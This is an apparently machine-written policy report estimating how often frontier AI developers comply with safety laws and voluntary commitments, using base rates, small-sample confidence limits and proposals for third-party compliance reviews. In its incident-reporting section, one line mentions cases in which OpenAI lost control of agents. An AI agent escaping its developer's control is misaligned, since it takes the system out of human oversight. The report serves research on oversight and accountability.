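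How well each past rate predicts compliance by AI developers depends on whether they share the features that produced it. Self-driving companies in California complied because officials could see their cars and withdraw their permission to operate. Officials also know who the main AI developers are, but they can't observe a model's training from outside the company, and SB 53 does not require a licence. The 95% rate for self-driving companies therefore needs a large downward adjustment for anything that happens inside an AI company. The 21% rate for crypto firms was low partly because many small firms could not meet an expensive licensing standard. Publishing a document costs a large AI developer very little, so that rate is a poor guide to how often developers will publish required documents.

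Compliance depends at least as much on the kind of duty as on the industry. The robotaxi company Cruise held every permit it needed but left the most important fact out of its report on a 2023 crash, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A forecast of compliance with frontier AI rules therefore needs a separate starting rate for each duty.

### How the same companies kept earlier promises

The closest comparison is AI developers' own record of keeping the public promises they made before any law bound them. Breaking those promises carried no penalty, so developers will probably comply with a law somewhat more often than they kept their promises.

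In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

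The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The 53% is a score based on public evidence, not the share of promises that companies kept. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no such evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company that kept a promise without publicizing it would appear to have broken it. Other choices raised the scores. Companies that made no audio or image models still got credit for the commitment to watermark such content. The average score on that commitment was 92% overall, but 84% among the eight companies that did make such models.

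Joining a forum for sharing information was much easier for the companies than actually sharing information. All 16 belonged to such a forum, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that only seven (44%) belonged to one that shared information about risks, and that two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government.

Security for model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but it could not exceed 21% with 11 companies at zero and none of the other five above 67%. The low score is weak evidence of poor security, because some companies may have sensibly withheld details that could help a thief.

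The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, by scoring AI developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six.

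Changes in method exaggerate both the rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that disclose well in the first year of a law may also disclose less in later years.

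The record was not clearly better in 2026. In July, a think tank ranked Anthropic first but found that the industry as a whole fell short on safety, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

Companies seem more likely to meet a promise that names an action and a date. In a 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General, OpenAI promised to add a director to its non-profit foundation's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. It had a year to do so and made the appointment about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, notes that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent in this way, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent.

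A larger test of whether firms keep promises with deadlines is under way. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They did not agree on a date for the auditors to finish, so all six could meet the December deadline before any audit is complete.

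### What a perfect record from seven developers proves

Suppose a law binds seven developers and all seven comply. The observed compliance rate is 100%, but seven is a small number. Let *f* be the chance that any one developer fails. If the developers act independently, the chance that all seven comply is

(1 − *f*)⁷.

Developers with a 35% failure rate would still produce a perfect record in seven cases about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to 35%.

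If none of *n* developers fails to comply, the highest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 39% for the six American developers that have all published safety frameworks, and 22% for 12 developers. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 developers with no failures, far more than SB 53 is likely to cover. If one of seven developers fails, the observed failure rate is 14% and the limit rises to 52%.

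If the seven are the only developers the law binds, their compliance rate this year is 100%, with no sampling error. The 35% is a limit on the underlying tendency to fail, which matters for predicting whether they will comply at the next deadline or whether a new developer will comply. Zhu similarly uses confidence intervals to describe the process behind framework revisions, despite aiming to collect every public version.

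The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently, but they face the same deadlines and can copy each other. If all seven followed the first, their perfect record would count as a single observation, and the limit would be 95%. The same problem affects the EU training-data summaries. None of the 21 graded summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI reached 60% for usefulness. Treated as 21 independent tests, they imply that the true pass rate is at most 13%. But each company tends to write its summaries in the same way, and if each counts only once, the limit is 45%.

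One reason to use base rates is that older cases enlarge the sample. Adding seven compliant AI developers to the 20 of 21 self-driving companies that complied gives 27 of 28, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 16%. But this estimate holds only if AI developers behave like self-driving companies, so it still depends on the choice of reference class.

### Counting by firm, model or computing power

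Suppose six of the seven developers each release two models and document both. The seventh releases eight models, documents none, and uses 30% of the group's computing power. Compliance is 86% by firm (six of seven), 60% by model (12 of 20), and 70% by computing power. If the seventh were instead a start-up with one undocumented model and 1% of the computing power, compliance would still be 86% by firm, but 92% by model and 99% by computing power.

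The EU's training-data summaries show a similar gap. By early December 2026, 88% of the companies in the Dublin count had published at least one summary, but only 63% of the models had one. Nobody can reliably break these rates down by computing power, because developers rarely disclose how much they use. Wan and colleagues found that computing power was among the subjects companies were least open about.

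Each unit suits a different purpose. A regulator deciding whom to contact needs a count of firms, while a publisher looking for its own articles in training data needs a count of models. Computing power is a better guide to how much of the most advanced development a rule has reached, although a model trained with less of it can also be dangerous.

An average compliance rate can be misleading about catastrophic risk. If each of seven developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping its security commitments for a year, the expected compliance rate is 95%, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. If that failure lets someone steal a dangerous model, the other six developers' good security does not undo the theft. A late report about a harmless incident would also count as one failure, so the seriousness of failures matters as well as their number.

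### Reasons to expect higher compliance

There are few frontier developers, so a regulator can contact all of them and notice when one fails to file. That makes it fairly easy to run a sweep, one of the two designs with the fastest rises in compliance. The early results support this argument as it applies to publication duties, since all six of the best-known American developers have published a safety framework.

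Frontier AI developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The evidence suggests that money helps firms file a document but does much less to improve its content. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked all five Frontier Model Forum members it covered in the middle, behind IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. The index suggests that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The best EU training-data summaries also came from small developers.

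Public attention gives the big companies a further reason to comply. It may help explain why Frontier Model Forum members did so much better on the White House commitments, though they were also more likely to have relevant work to publish. Direct government requests seem to have more force. In 2026 OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models. In both cases officials knew which models they were worried about, and they can't make such a request about a problem that a company hasn't disclosed.

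### Reasons to expect lower compliance

Much of the work that AI developers promise in their safety frameworks happens inside the company. That is a strong reason for caution, because the worst gaps between reported and actual compliance appeared where outsiders could not check, as with the factory audits in Gujarat. Nobody has compared AI developers' reports with independent measurements in the same way, so the size of the gap is unknown.

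**Self-written standards** can raise the compliance rate even when conduct doesn't change. If a developer breaks two of the ten promises in its framework and deletes those two from the next version, its compliance rises from 80% to 100%. Zhu found that developers often weaken or drop commitments. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change. A high compliance rate therefore means less if the developer has been lowering its own standard.

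When firms release models quickly, they have more documents to write, but publication has roughly kept up so far. In the Dublin count, the share of models with a training-data summary barely changed between August and December 2026. The count doesn't measure whether the safety work behind the documents has also kept up.

Competitive pressure could make several developers fail together. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. One company's risky release could then allow another to lower its safeguards without breaking its own framework. No one has measured how often this happens, but it is another reason not to treat the seven developers as independent cases.

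**Political influence** has both weakened and added to the pressure on developers to comply. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty before passing the bill. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Such pressure may work while it lasts, but it depends on the government of the day. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary.

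### Starting ranges for each duty

These ranges are for large developers in the first few years of a new law. They are starting points, and better evidence should replace them.

| Duty | Starting range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a required document | 85–100% of developers; 55–75% of models | Mostly data |
| Publishing an adequate training-data summary | 0–45% of developers | Data, from five companies |
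| Publishing an adequate safety framework | 40–90% of developers | Judgement |
| Following the framework for a year without a serious breach | 40–80% of developers | Judgement |
| Reporting a legally reportable incident on time | 30–90% of incidents | Judgement |

The range for publishing a document, counted by firm, is based on the six out of six American developers with a safety framework and the 28 of 32 companies with at least one training-data summary. Its lower end is higher than the small-numbers calculation alone would justify, because publishing takes little effort and a missing document is easy to notice. The range counted by model runs from just below 57%, the current rate without Microsoft, to 75%, the rate if Google's summaries turn out to cover all its models.

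A training-data summary counts as adequate here if it scores at least 60% for both transparency and usefulness. The five large developers' summaries all failed this test, which puts the upper limit of the estimated compliance rate at 45% when each company counts once. The legal standard may be easier to meet, in which case the estimated range is too low.

The range for safety frameworks is higher because SB 53 does not set a quality standard, so most large developers can probably meet its requirements. Nobody has published a count of how many frameworks are legally adequate.

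The range for how often developers follow their frameworks is based on compliance rates in other industries. Among the largest US waste-water dischargers, 75% to 80% avoid reporting a significant violation in a given year. Those are large plants with permits and clear numerical limits, so 80% is a reasonable upper end for companies whose conduct is harder to check. The lower end is close to the 35% compliance rate implied by the study in which 65% of websites ignored visitors' refusals of cookies. The true rate could be above 80%, because a developer can bring itself into compliance by weakening its framework.

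The estimate for incident reporting has the weakest evidence behind it, because no available figure measures how often companies report the incidents that a law covers. In the nearest cases, US states reported about 8% of health violations under the lead rule to the EPA, OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of the cases in which it lost control of agents, and about 5% of the crash reports Tesla filed were potentially late. The reporting rate is likely to be near the top of the estimated range when a victim outside the company has noticed the incident, and near the bottom when only a few employees know. It could fall below 30% if companies interpret the legal definition of an incident narrowly.

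### What third-party compliance reviews would add

An outside reviewer could replace some of this judgement with data. In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation examines whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and how the developer applies it would keep risks acceptably low. A developer that follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

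A thorough reviewer would break the framework into specific controls and check each one against internal records, staff interviews and technical systems. If 54 of 60 controls were in place, compliance would be 90%. The reviewer could also identify promises too vague to test, which the developer could then rewrite. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. A review might therefore improve compliance as well as measure it.

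How much outsiders learn depends on the kind of review. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm examines material such as public documents and organisation charts. The developer announces only that the review took place and does not delay any plans because of the findings. Such a review would add little beyond another act of formal compliance. In the most demanding version, specialists join the accountants and examine technical systems every year. The developer publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

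Finding a suitable reviewer would be difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews but poorly for knowledge of AI. AI evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths, so the two might need to work together. Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

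By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Those tests could show what a model can do, but checking whether the developer kept its promises would still require access to its records. The auditors due under the White House accord could check this if the companies give them access and publish the results.
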